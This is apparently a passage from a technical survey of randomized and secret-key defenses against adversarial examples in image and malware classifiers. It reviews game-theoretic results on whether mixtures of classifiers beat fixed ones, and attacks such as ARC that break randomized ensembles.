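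The third defense, *diffusion purification*, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Its accuracy under attack was 88 percent with fresh noise, 67 percent with one fixed noise pattern and 83 percent when it alternated between two patterns. With three patterns, it was as robust as with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic removal of noise.

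This result supports their case less clearly than the other two, since fixing the noise raised the error rate under attack from 12 to 33 percent. But three fixed patterns hide very little from an attacker who can optimize against all of them. They still worked as well as fresh noise, which suggests that the changing noise interfered with this attack and that a better one might have done more damage. Gao and colleagues also warn that diffusion purification is so complex and takes so much computation that its robustness is hard to assess.

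Fixed defenses are easier to test because an evaluator can check a grid of points near an image and see whether a gradient attack misses any that fool the classifier. Lucas and colleagues did this for a deterministic defense that other researchers had already broken. A single run of PGD found 63 percent of the images that at least one search method had shown to be vulnerable, while the grid search found 95 percent. On an undefended network the figures were 92 and 98 percent, so the defense had mainly made the errors harder to find. But fixing the noise in randomized smoothing removes its mathematical guarantee of robustness, which holds only if the noise is random.

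Whether one success is the right measure of an attack depends on what the attacker gains and loses. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* measures the average error on a single draw. That is reasonable for a spammer who sends a million copies of a message and earns a little from each one delivered. If 5 percent of the copies, or 50,000, get through, the spammer earns 5 percent of the maximum.

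Average error also matters when the attacker loses something by failing. Suppose each try succeeds with probability 5 percent, and the attacker gains $G$ from a success and loses $s$ from a failure. Another try is worthwhile only if $0.05\,G>0.95\,s$, so the gain must be more than 19 times the loss. An impostor who risks arrest at a border gate may not try even once, while a malware author who can upload files to a scanner for free has no reason to stop.

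### Keys in front of the network

When the defender's secret is fixed, the attacker cannot simply retry until a random draw is favorable. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposes a secret-key defense that follows Kerckhoffs's principle. It assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can observe the output for any input, but has no direct access to the secret part of the system.

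*Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) uses a key to shuffle the pixels within each block of an image. The defender trains the network on shuffled images and applies the same shuffle to every image the network receives. A block of 16 pixels can be shuffled in 16! (about 21 trillion) ways, far too many to try them all. To test the defense, the researchers simulated an attacker who guesses a key at random, shuffles the image with it, runs PGD and then reverses the shuffle.

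The number of possible keys is a poor measure of security against an attacker who can do better than guess. Unlike someone trying to read an encrypted message, someone attacking a classifier doesn't need the key, only an image that the classifier mislabels. The attacker may find such an image by querying the classifier, without learning the key, just as Lowd and Meek's spammer found passing messages by testing a filter. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker never sees the model's output under the correct key, which isn't true of a public service that shows users its labels. The defender can replace the key, but has to retrain the model to do so.

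Keys have a more plausible use against *transfer*, where an attacker prepares an altered input on one model and uses it against another. *Sitatapatra* (2019) builds secret polynomial functions into the layers of a network, so that inputs altered to fool a network with one key don't fool a network with a different key. An attacker who can observe the inputs and outputs of one such system can still construct altered inputs that fool it, according to the paper. But if a manufacturer gives every camera its own key, breaking one camera's classifier doesn't break all the others.

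*The Taboo Trap* (2018) applies the same idea to a detector of unusual activity inside the network. A vendor could sell consumer and industrial versions with different keys, so that attacks developed on the cheaper consumer version would fail on the industrial one. The vendor could also change the key after an attack.

Researchers have since studied keyed defenses for deployed malware detectors. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that there are only a few common ways to preprocess a file, so attackers can approximate the one in use and build attacks that transfer to the real detector. It proposes encrypting the file with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher, before the model reads it. The system splits the file into 16-byte blocks and encrypts each separately with the same secret key. Identical blocks therefore stay identical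 after encryption, which gives the model patterns to learn from.

With enough rounds of encryption, changing one byte scrambles the whole block in a way an attacker without the key can't predict, so an attack prepared on a substitute model should transfer poorly. But the cipher doesn't stop an attacker from submitting modified files and checking which ones the detector accepts.

### What hidden random bits can guarantee

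Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, tried to prove how much protection a secret gives. Their system works as follows:

1. For each of $M$ simple classifiers, the defender randomly assigns every class to one of two groups, for example cats and trucks to group +1 and dogs and ships to group −1. The assignments stay secret.
2. Each classifier learns to tell its two groups apart.
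3. An image produces $M$ answers. The system compares them with the list of groups assigned to each class and finds the class that matches best.
4. If fewer than a share $r$ of the answers disagree with that class, the system outputs it. Otherwise it refuses to classify the image.

Suppose an attacker wants the system to mistake a cat for a dog. About half of the classifiers put cats and dogs in the same group, so their answers already match. The attacker has to flip the others without knowing how they group the remaining classes. If each of these flips fails with probability at least $\delta$, the expected share of answers that match "dog" is at most

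$$\frac12+\frac12(1-\delta)=1-\frac\delta2.$$

The system outputs "dog" only if the share of matching answers exceeds $1-r$. When $r$ is smaller than $\delta/2$, the probability of this is at most

$$e^{-2M(\delta/2-r)^2}.$$

With $\delta=1/2$ and $r=0.1$, the bound is about 11 percent for 50 classifiers and about 1 in 8,000 for 200.

The proof covers an attacker who queries the finished system, but only if the attacker chooses all the queries before seeing any answers. Each classifier can affect an answer only when the system is on the borderline between a class and a refusal, so these queries reveal almost nothing about individual classifiers. The proof does not cover queries that depend on earlier answers. Shi and colleagues note that direct query attacks need at least 10,000 such queries, and they exclude these attacks.

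The guarantee also depends on an unproved assumption that no allowed change flips a random classifier's output too often. Shi and colleagues checked this by attacking 40 of these classifiers with images prepared on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The assumption held for most pairs of classes, but many images were vulnerable when the target was "frog". They suspect that each classifier learns to recognize frogs separately, whatever other classes are grouped with them. The full system resisted an attacker who used ten rounds of queries to train a substitute model. However, that attacker used only a small network and a one-step attack, and refusals counted as successful defenses.

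Adversarial training might not help, because it tends to raise each classifier's ordinary error. The defender would then have to increase $r$ to avoid refusing legitimate images, and a larger $r$ weakens the guarantee.

Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, prove a result that does allow adaptive queries, provided the defender redraws the secret after each one. Their method divides the space of inputs into random cells and gives every point in a cell the same label, namely the one that an accurate ordinary classifier gives to most of the data there. An altered input can get a different label only if it lands in a different cell. For inputs with $d$ features and cells of diameter $D$, a change of length $\varepsilon$ crosses into another cell with probability at most a constant times

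$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt d}{D}.$$

An attacker who can see the cells can search for any boundary within reach, and the bound for this attacker has $d$ in place of $\sqrt d$. Hiding the cells therefore improves the bound by a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values.

The guarantee is still too weak for such images. To limit the probability to 10 percent for a change of length 0.5, the cells would need a diameter of about 280, ignoring the constant. But with pixel values between 0 and 1, no two images are more than about 55 apart, so a single cell could hold them all. The result is more useful for data with few dimensions or widely separated classes.

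If the defender redraws the cells only after every $k$ queries, they must be $k$ times as large to give the same guarantee. Redrawing them for every query again lets an attacker benefit from repetition, because a 10 percent chance of success per query becomes more than 99 percent over 50 independent tries.

### Changing the models and remembering the queries

Some defenders keep a collection of models and vary which ones they use, which is called *moving-target defense*. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang and Chen, 2018) applies this to decision trees, which classify an email by testing its features one after another. In an ordinary collection of 100 trees trained on spam, 9 of the 57 features appeared in at least 80 of the trees, so an attacker could concentrate on those. Yang and Chen made the trees more varied by penalizing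 features that are easy to exploit. A random subset of the trees then classifies each message.

In one example, a spam filter has three trees. A spammer has to change one feature if the filter uses only the first tree, and two if all three trees vote. If the filter uses the first and second trees, or the second and third, and delivers a message only when both approve it, the spammer has to change three features.

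Much of this improvement comes from requiring both trees to agree, which doesn't need randomness and may block more legitimate mail. An attacker can also get past the random choice by sending the same message repeatedly. The message with two changes still fools the first and third trees. If the filter picks a new pair for every message, with each pair equally likely, this message gets through one time in three, and there is a 98 percent chance that at least one of ten copies gets through.

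Defenders can counter repeated queries by remembering past ones. The simplest method is to store each answer and return it whenever the same input arrives again, so the attacker never gets a new random draw for that input. The attacker can evade this by changing a single pixel. A more thorough system computes a compact fingerprint of each input, compares it with those of recent inputs, and blocks or flags an account that submits too many near-duplicates. This targets query attacks, which normally test a long series of slightly different inputs to find the classifier's boundary.

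Such a system has to tolerate some similar inputs, because ordinary users also upload several photographs of the same scene. An attacker who knows the rule can make queries less alike or spread them over many accounts, but this makes the attack slower and more expensive. Tracking is least effective against transfer attacks, which are developed mostly on another model. Shi and colleagues note that these attacks can succeed after ten or fewer rounds of queries, and sometimes without any.

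## 2020–2026: Does the game between classifier and attacker have an equilibrium?

Many randomized defenses failed once attackers adapted to them, but a better mixture of classifiers might still beat every fixed one if the game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. If it has one, some fixed classifier does at least as well as any mixture, even when the attacker knows that classifier. Between 2020 and 2022, three groups proved compatible results about different versions of the game. One proved that no pure equilibrium exists, and another proved that the players can always come as close as they like to a mixed equilibrium. The third proved that a pure equilibrium does exist when there are two labels.

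### Why best responses chase each other

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, began with an equilibrium they considered trivial. Suppose positive and negative examples follow two bell curves on a line, and the classifier's boundary lies halfway between them. The attacker moves every point by the full budget ε toward the other class. Both curves shift inward, but the best boundary is still halfway between them, so neither player can improve.

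This attacker wastes much of the effort, moving points that are too far away to cross the boundary and points that the classifier already gets wrong. Pinot and colleagues therefore made the attacker pay a small price. If $h$ is the classifier, $\phi$ the attack and $R(h,\phi)$ the resulting share of errors, the game is

$$\min_h\max_\phi\;\big[R(h,\phi)-\lambda\,\Omega(\phi)\big].$$

Here $\Omega$ is either the share of points moved or the average distance moved, and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The game is still zero-sum, so the attacker's penalty for moving points counts as a gain for the defender.

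Suppose the attacker is penalized for each point moved. The best attack moves only correctly labeled points that can reach the other side of the boundary. The true positives leave the strip of width ε on the positive side, so only negatives remain there. The defender's best response is to label this strip negative and, by the same reasoning, the strip on the other side positive. But the new classifier correctly labels the points that crossed the old boundary, so the attacker has to change the attack. Pinot and colleagues prove that no two pure strategies are best responses to each other, with either kind of penalty and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

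The same construction produces a mixture that beats any fixed classifier in this game. Let $h_1$ be the fixed classifier and $h_2$ the version with the two strips relabeled. The defender uses $h_1$ with probability 0.9 and $h_2$ otherwise, and moving a point reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.2. The table shows the attacker's maximum payoff from one point after this deduction.

| Original point | Against $h_1$ alone | Against the mixture |
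|---|---|---|
| In a strip, $h_1$ correct | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| In a strip, $h_1$ wrong | 1 | 0.9 |
| Farther away, $h_1$ correct | 0 | 0 |
| Farther away, $h_1$ wrong | 1 | 1 |

The cost of moving points stops the attacker from exploiting $h_2$. Moving a correctly labeled point from farther away into a strip fools only $h_2$, so the attacker gains 0.1 at a cost of 0.2. The argument holds whenever the probability of using $h_1$ is greater than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. If moving points cost nothing, the attacker would move these points too, and the mixture could lose more than it gained.

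### A mixture tested twice

To build such a mixture for images, Pinot and colleagues trained one network adversarially, then trained a second in the ordinary way on images altered to fool the first. The system used the first network 80 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10, the mixture classified 55 percent of images correctly under a PGD attack, compared with 42 percent for adversarial training alone. On unaltered images, it classified 80 percent correctly, compared with 83 percent. The attacker knew both networks and their probabilities, and followed the gradient of the average loss. However, this attacker faced no penalty for changes within the size limit, so the theorem did not guarantee the improvement.

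Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that an attacker who tries to increase the average loss over the defender's classifiers can miss an attack that works. The attacker is in effect attacking an average of the classifiers, which the defender never uses. Suppose the defender picks one of two linear classifiers by a coin toss. Their boundaries are at right angles, the input lies 0.9 from each, and the attacker can move it by 1. Moving the input straight toward either boundary takes it across and fools the system half the time. But the average loss rises fastest along the diagonal, and moving that way brings the input only 0.71 closer to each boundary, which fools neither classifier.

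Searching harder doesn't help, because the diagonal has the highest average loss in this example. In one of Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests, restarting the averaged attack from ten random points raised the mixture's measured accuracy from 61.1 to 62.95 percent.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each one, it estimates the nearest boundary and adjusts the perturbation to cross it. It keeps the adjustment only if the mixture's average accuracy does not rise. Against neural networks, whose boundaries are curved, it repeats this in small steps. For linear classifiers with two labels, they prove that if every classifier is right on the original input and a successful attack exists, ARC finds one.

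They then built mixtures using Pinot and colleagues' method and attacked them in both ways. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Network | Adversarial training alone | Mixture, averaged PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

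When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the mixture's probabilities, accuracy under the ARC attack was highest when the defender always used the first network rather than mixing the two. The theorem still holds, because it assumes an attacker who is penalized for changing inputs and a second classifier that is an exact best response. But the original experiment no longer supports using such mixtures in practice.

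### An equilibrium in mixed strategies

Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists when both players randomize. Meunier and colleagues answered this for an attacker who can move data by at most ε but faces no penalty for moving it within that limit. The attacker chooses a whole distribution $Q$ of altered data, which must be obtainable from the original distribution by such moves without changing any labels. The attacker may spread copies of a single original over several places.

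Spreading gives the attacker no advantage against a known classifier or mixture, because the attacker can simply use the worst point. It matters when the attacker has to commit first. Let $\mathcal A$ be the set of distributions within budget, $\mu$ the defender's mixture and $\ell$ the loss. Meunier and colleagues prove that

$$\inf_\mu\max_{Q\in\mathcal A}\mathbb E\,\ell\;=\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal A}\inf_\mu\mathbb E\,\ell,$$

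so the duality gap is zero. ("Inf" replaces "min" because the defender may be able to approach the lowest value without reaching it.)

Von Neumann's theorem covers only finitely many pure strategies, so the proof uses a later minimax theorem by Ky Fan. This requires three things:

- The payoff must be linear in each player's strategy, or at least curve the right way. Expected loss is linear in both $\mu$ and $Q$.
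- One player's set of strategies must be convex and compact, and the other's must be convex. The attacker's set is compact because no data can travel farther than ε.
- When a sequence of attacks approaches a limit, the limiting attack must be at least as damaging as the sequence suggests. This holds for the error count if the classifier's score is continuous and a score of exactly zero counts as an error.

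The defender's family of classifiers does not have to be compact, so the result covers all parameter settings of a neural network. An optimal attack always exists. The defender can get arbitrarily close to the optimal loss, and can reach it if the family is finite.

A zero duality gap does not mean that the best mixture is better than the best single classifier.

### Computing the mixture

For a finite list of classifiers, Meunier and colleagues compute the best probabilities by repeating three steps. They find the strongest attack on the current mixture, measure each classifier's loss on the attacked data, and shift probability away from the classifiers with high losses. If there are $K$ classifiers, no loss exceeds $M$ and the attack is accurate to within $\delta$, then the best mixture found in $T$ rounds is within

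$$2\delta+2M\sqrt{K/T}$$

of the optimum. With two classifiers and $M=1$, it takes 800 rounds to bring the second term down to 0.1. The first term may be the greater obstacle, because finding the strongest attack is usually NP-hard. A second algorithm avoids the exact maximum. It samples points from each perturbation set and computes a smooth average that gives most weight to the most damaging ones.

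In a simulation with ten linear classifiers, the best mixture had lower adversarial risk than the best single classifier once ε exceeded 2. On CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues trained up to four networks together and adjusted the probability of using each one during training. Accuracy under attack was a little more than 1 percentage point higher than with ordinary adversarial training. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. The tests used versions of PGD adapted to mixtures. Dbouk and Shanbhag's results suggest that such attacks can overstate a mixture's robustness by far more than 1 point.

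The guarantee for a fixed list also doesn't extend to networks whose weights change during training. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for that case. The defender moves each network's weights down the gradient and shifts probability toward networks with lower losses. The attacker adds noise to the steps of PGD to draw altered images at random, favoring those with high losses. Xie and colleagues prove that an idealized continuous-time version approaches a mixed equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as $1/T$ with running time $T$. The practical algorithm takes discrete steps with a fixed number of networks, so the proof does not cover it directly.

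### A better classifier for the three points

Meunier and colleagues give an example on the line with negatives at 0, positives at −1 and +1, and an attacker who can move each point by up to 1. An even mixture of two linear rules lowers the adversarial risk from 1 to 3/4. But a defender who may use any classifier can label everything positive. That rule is wrong on the negative half of the data, and no attack can make it worse, so its risk is 1/2.

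No classifier, fixed or random, does better than the constant one. The attacker can move every positive point to 0, where the negative points already are, and any label given there is wrong half the time. The constant classifier and this attack therefore form a pure equilibrium. The 3/4 mixture was optimal only because the defender had to choose from two poor rules.

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that a pure equilibrium always exists when there are two labels, the attacker can alter data up to a fixed limit without penalty, and the defender may label any region of Euclidean space positive. The attacker's strategy is again a distribution of altered data, which may split one original data point among several altered versions, but the defender needs only one fixed classifier.

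### Pairing the positives with the negatives

Their explanation comes from optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Suppose the two labels are equally common. Pair each positive example with a negative one so that as few pairs as possible are more than 2ε apart, and let $D_\varepsilon$ be the share of pairs that are. The lowest possible adversarial risk is then

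$$R^*=\tfrac12\,(1-D_\varepsilon).$$

If the two members of a pair have different true labels and are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to the midpoint. The classifier then receives the same input for both, so it must be wrong on one of them. Choosing the label at random doesn't lower the expected number of errors, because the probabilities of error on the two members add up to 1.

The defender's side uses a theorem by Volker Strassen. It says that if the best pairing leaves a share $D_\varepsilon$ of pairs too far apart, there is a region where the positives outnumber the nearby negatives by that much. More precisely, let $p_1(A)$ be the share of positives in a region $A$, and let $p_0(A^{2\varepsilon})$ be the share of negatives within 2ε of it. Then

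$$D_\varepsilon=\sup_A\,\big[p_1(A)-p_0(A^{2\varepsilon})\big].$$

The defender labels everything within ε of $A$ positive and everything else negative. Positives that start in $A$ are classified correctly, because the attacker cannot move them out of the positive zone. Negatives that start more than 2ε from $A$ are also classified correctly, because the attacker cannot move them into it. The risk is therefore at most $\tfrac12[1-p_1(A)+p_0(A^{2\varepsilon})]$, which the defender can bring arbitrarily close to the attacker's guarantee.

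With the three points and ε = 1, every positive is within 2 of a negative, so $D_\varepsilon=0$ and the risk is 1/2. If the positives at +1 are moved to +5, half of the pairs are more than 2 apart and the risk falls to 1/4. The region $A$ is then the point 5. The defender labels everything between 4 and 6 positive and accepts errors on the positives at −1.

This argument shows that the two players' guarantees are equal, but not that a best region exists. Pydi and Jog prove by a different method that one exists in Euclidean space. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a version of the theorem that does not require the data to have a density, so it also covers data concentrated at a few points.

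### What the attacker's price changes

The three points also show why Pinot and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Suppose the attacker incurs a penalty of 0.2 for each point it moves. Moving points gains it nothing against the constant classifier, so it leaves the data alone. The defender then prefers an error-free rule that labels a point positive if it lies more than 1/2 from 0. The attacker responds by moving every positive to 0 and every negative to +1, and the defender reverses the labels. The reversed rule is wrong on all the original data, so the attacker stops moving points. The defender then switches the labels back, and the cycle repeats.

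The best fixed classifier in this game is still the constant one, with a score of 0.5. The defender can reach 0.4 with a mixture that labels everything positive 40 percent of the time, labels everything negative 40 percent of the time, and uses the accurate rule otherwise. This mixture misclassifies an unmoved point with probability 0.4 and a moved one with probability 0.6, so the attacker's gain from moving a point exactly equals the penalty for moving it.

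However, this score subtracts the attacker's penalty for moving points. If the attacker moves every point anyway, the mixture is wrong 60 percent of the time, while the constant classifier is wrong at most half the time. The mixture therefore has a higher adversarial risk by the ordinary measure, which omits the penalty, even though it wins the penalized game.

| | Does the attacker pay for changes? | Classifiers allowed | Equilibrium |
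|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | Yes | Signs of continuous functions, two labels | No pure one |
| Meunier and colleagues | No | Mixtures from any given family | Mixed, at least approximately |
| Pydi and Jog | No | Any rule with two labels | Pure |

The penalty also determines whether the attacker benefits from seeing the classifier. With a penalty of 0.2, an attacker who commits first can guarantee only 0.4, while one who responds to a fixed classifier gets at least 0.5. Pinot and colleagues conclude that an attack meant to work on every classifier must be weaker than one tailored to a particular classifier. This no longer holds without a penalty, because moving every positive to 0 causes errors on half the data for any classifier, and no tailored attack does more damage to the constant classifier.

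A deployed network fits none of these games exactly. Its architecture limits which rules it can represent, as the list of two linear rules did, so Pydi and Jog's theorem doesn't rule out a benefit from mixing. But the theorem does show that, when there are two labels and the attacker isn't penalized for changing inputs, a mixture can help only if the defender's family lacks a good enough single classifier. In that case, a single classifier from a larger family might work just as well.

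### A loss that can miss the equilibrium

Even if a good fixed classifier exists, training may not find it, because training minimizes a smooth *surrogate loss* $\phi$ instead of the error count. This loss depends on how strongly the score favors the correct label. Robey and colleagues objected that such a loss misleads the attacker when there are more than two labels. Frank and Niles-Weed found a problem that remains even with two labels and a perfect attacker.

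They call a loss *adversarially consistent* if driving the worst-case surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the adversarial risk to its minimum, whatever the data. For continuous losses that fall to zero as the score improves, they prove that this holds exactly when

$$\inf_a\;\tfrac12\big[\phi(a)+\phi(-a)\big]\;<\;\phi(0).$$

When both labels are equally likely, some nonzero score must have a lower expected loss than a score of zero. No convex loss meets this condition, because the average of a convex function's values at $a$ and $-a$ is never below its value at zero. This excludes the logistic loss, which is the two-label form of cross-entropy, and the usual SVM loss.

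In the three-point example, suppose a classifier gives a score of −0.01 near 0 and +0.01 near −1 and +1. It assigns the same labels as the accurate rule, so the attacker can fool it on every input and its adversarial risk is 1. But its scores are so small that its worst-case logistic loss is about 0.698, barely above the minimum of 0.693. As the scores shrink further, the loss approaches the minimum while the risk stays at 1, even though the constant classifier has a risk of only 1/2.

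The *ramp loss* avoids this. It equals 1 for scores that favor the wrong label, falls in a straight line to 0 at some positive score $\rho$, and stays there. The timid classifier has a worst-case ramp loss of 1, while a classifier that confidently labels everything positive has a loss of 1/2. But the ramp loss is not convex, and it is flat wherever the classifier is wrong, so gradients are of little use for training there.

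Convex losses may rarely fail in practice. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) reports that, when the data have a density, losses that fail the condition still work on a particular distribution if and only if the best robust classifier is essentially unique. It is essentially unique if some optimal attack leaves almost no places where both labels are equally likely. With the three points, the optimal attack makes the labels equally likely everywhere, and "always positive" and "always negative" are equally good.

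Frank also bounds the excess adversarial risk of an imperfectly trained classifier. For an adversarially consistent loss, it is at most the excess surrogate loss divided by the difference between the two sides of the condition. For the ramp loss that difference is 1/2, so a classifier whose worst-case ramp loss is 0.02 above the minimum has an adversarial risk at most 0.04 above the minimum. Both minimums are taken over all possible classifiers, so the bound doesn't establish whether a given network can come that close.

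### More labels and finite data

Pydi and Jog were unsure how far their equilibrium result extends beyond two labels. Later work covers any number of labels by letting the classifier output probabilities, which amounts to letting it randomize. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study this version with a general cost function for moving data, which can represent either a limit on the attacker's changes or a penalty for them. Under mild conditions on the cost function, an optimal classifier and an optimal attack both exist. This partly answers the question that Pinot and colleagues left open about attackers who face a penalty.

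In practice the defender knows only a sample of the data. Kim and Kwon prove that the optimal classifier and attack for the sample approach those for the whole population as the sample grows. They also show that, with two labels, the optimal classifier is unique under further conditions on the data. Their central limit theorems show that when the sample is large, the estimate of the game's value follows a bell curve around its own average.

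These statistical results require a cost that varies regularly with distance, which the cost under a strict budget does not. At ε = 1/2, the attacker can only just bring the three points together in pairs, and the lowest possible risk is 1/2. If the positives lay at −1.001 and +1.001, the attacker could not do this, and the risk would be zero. Kim and Kwon give a similar example with three labels, in which an arbitrarily small shift in one class puts it out of reach of the other two.

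## 2022–2026: When a randomized classifier beats the deterministic ones

Pydi and Jog's theorem doesn't cover defenders who must choose from a limited family of classifiers or who need more than two labels. In either case, a randomized classifier can have lower adversarial risk than every deterministic one available. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when this happens in a limited family.

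### The matching penny gap

Suppose the defender draws a classifier $f$ from a mixture $\mu$. For an example $x$ with label $y$, define

$$V(x,y)=\Pr_{f\sim\mu}\{f(x')\ne y\text{ for some }x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)\},\qquad S(x,y)=\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\Pr_{f\sim\mu}\{f(x')\ne y\}.$$

$V$ is the share of the mixture that the attacker could fool by tailoring the altered input to each classifier. $S$ is the largest share that any one altered input fools. The difference $\pi_\mu=V-S$, called the *matching penny gap*, is positive when the attacker has to guess which classifier the defender drew, as in the game of matching pennies.

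A single classifier's adversarial risk is the share of examples on which the attacker can fool it, so the average risk of the mixture's members is the average of $V$ over the data. The mixture's own adversarial risk is, by definition, the average of $S$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\mathbb E_{f\sim\mu}\big[R_\varepsilon(f)\big]-\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[\pi_\mu(x,y)\big].$$

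In Meunier and colleagues' example on the line, each rule has a risk of 1. The gap is 1/2 at the negative points, which make up half the data, and zero at the positive points. The expected gap is therefore 1/4, so the mixture's risk is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

A mixture's risk is never higher than the average risk of its members, but the defender could also use the best single classifier in the family. The mixture beats that classifier if and only if the expected gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and that classifier's risk. A mixture of a robust classifier and a fragile one therefore needs a large gap to beat the robust one alone.

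The gap can be as large as 1. Suppose the only data point lies at the origin, and each classifier in the family has a straight-line boundary at distance ε from it and mislabels everything on or beyond that line. The attacker can fool any known classifier in the family, but only by moving the point to the spot where the classifier's line touches the circle of radius ε. If the defender picks the line's direction at random, the attacker has no chance of guessing that spot, and the risk falls from 1 to 0.

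At the other extreme, the gap is always zero if the classifiers' positive regions are nested, as when the defender draws a random threshold for a single score. Any alteration that moves a negative example into the smallest region also moves it into all the larger ones. Random thresholds helped in the intrusion-detection games because stronger attacks earned more in those games.

### Two lines that do better together

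Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also give an example with four points in the plane. The attacker can move each point by up to 1, and the defender may use only linear classifiers. The table shows whether each of two such classifiers withstands every attack on a point, and the error when the defender picks one by a fair coin toss.

| Point | Label | Share of data | First classifier | Second classifier | Error of the coin toss |
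|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | + | 1/2 | Withstands | Withstands | 0 |
| (−2.7, 1.1) | − | 1/6 | Withstands | Fails | 1/2 |
| (2.7, 1.1) | − | 1/6 | Fails | Withstands | 1/2 |
| (0, −2) | − | 1/6 | Fails | Fails | 1/2 |

The first classifier labels a point positive if $0.825x_1+0.565x_2+0.537>0$, and the second is its mirror image. Each has a risk of 1/3.

No linear classifier does better. Let its score be $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$, with $w_1^2+w_2^2=1$. It withstands every attack on a point only if the point lies on the correct side of the line and more than 1 away from it. For (0, 1), (0, −2) and (−2.7, 1.1) this means

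$$w_2+b>1,\qquad 2w_2-b>1,\qquad 2.7w_1-1.1w_2-b>1.$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $w_2>2/3$. Adding the first and third gives $2.7w_1-0.1w_2>2$, so $w_1>0.765$. Then $w_1^2+w_2^2>1.03$, which is impossible. By symmetry, the same holds with (2.7, 1.1) in place of (−2.7, 1.1). No line can protect (0, 1) and both upper negatives, because the point halfway between those negatives would have to lie more than 1 from the line on the negative side, but it is only 0.1 away from (0, 1). A linear classifier that protects the positive point therefore protects at most one negative and loses at least 1/3 of the data, while one that does not protect the positive point loses at least half.

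The coin toss helps at (0, −2). The attacker has to move this point up and to the right to fool the first classifier, and up and to the left to fool the second. Fooling both at once would take a move of at least 1.05. The gap is 1/2 at this point and zero at the others, so the expected gap is 1/12 and the mixture's risk is 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4.

### With two labels, some threshold does at least as well

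A defender who isn't limited to straight-line decision boundaries can do even better. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that with two labels, for every randomized classifier there is a deterministic one with equal or lower adversarial risk.

Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the randomized classifier labels $x$ positive. For each threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, let $f_\alpha$ be the deterministic classifier that labels $x$ positive exactly when $h(x)>\alpha$. Now consider the worst attack on a single example:

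- If the example is negative, the attacker looks for the altered input with the highest $h$. If that value is $s$, the randomized classifier errs with probability $s$. The attacker can fool $f_\alpha$ when $\alpha<s$, which is a share $s$ of all thresholds.
- If the example is positive, the attacker looks for the lowest $h$. If that value is $m$, the randomized classifier errs with probability $1-m$. The attacker can fool $f_\alpha$ when $\alpha>m$, which is a share $1-m$ of all thresholds.

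Averaging over the data gives

$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\int_0^1R_\varepsilon(f_\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

The randomized classifier's risk is the average risk of the threshold classifiers, so at least one of them does as well or better.

In the example with two lines, $h$ can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, which leaves two threshold classifiers. For $\alpha$ below 1/2, a point is positive if either line labels it positive. This rule fails on all three negatives and has a risk of 1/2. For $\alpha$ of 1/2 or more, a point is positive only if both lines label it positive. This rule never fails, because no allowed move of a negative point fools both lines. The mixture's risk of 1/4 is the average of these two risks, but the defender can use the second rule alone and have zero risk.

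The better rule labels a wedge positive, so it is not linear. In general, thresholding a finite mixture produces a weighted vote among its classifiers, and that vote may not belong to the same family as they do. For a classifier that adds random noise to its input, thresholding gives a form of randomized smoothing whose cutoff can differ from one half.

Finite mixtures offer no advantage if the family already contains these votes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that it does whenever the union and intersection of any two of its positive regions are also positive regions in the family. The family of all classifiers meets this condition, as does the family of thresholds on a single score. Linear classifiers do not meet it, and networks of a fixed size generally don't either. A vote among four networks is itself a larger network that has to run all four for every query, whereas a mixture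 runs only one.

### Limits for mixtures of networks

In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) give the saving in computation as their main reason for using mixtures. Their earlier attack had broken the mixtures of Pinot and colleagues, and in this paper they ask when a mixture of given classifiers can help at all.

Suppose two classifiers have adversarial risks $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, and let $q$ be the share of examples on which the attacker can fool either one but not both at once. If the defender uses the first with probability $p$, the mixture's risk is

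$$p\,\eta_1+(1-p)\,\eta_2-q\min\{p,1-p\}.$$

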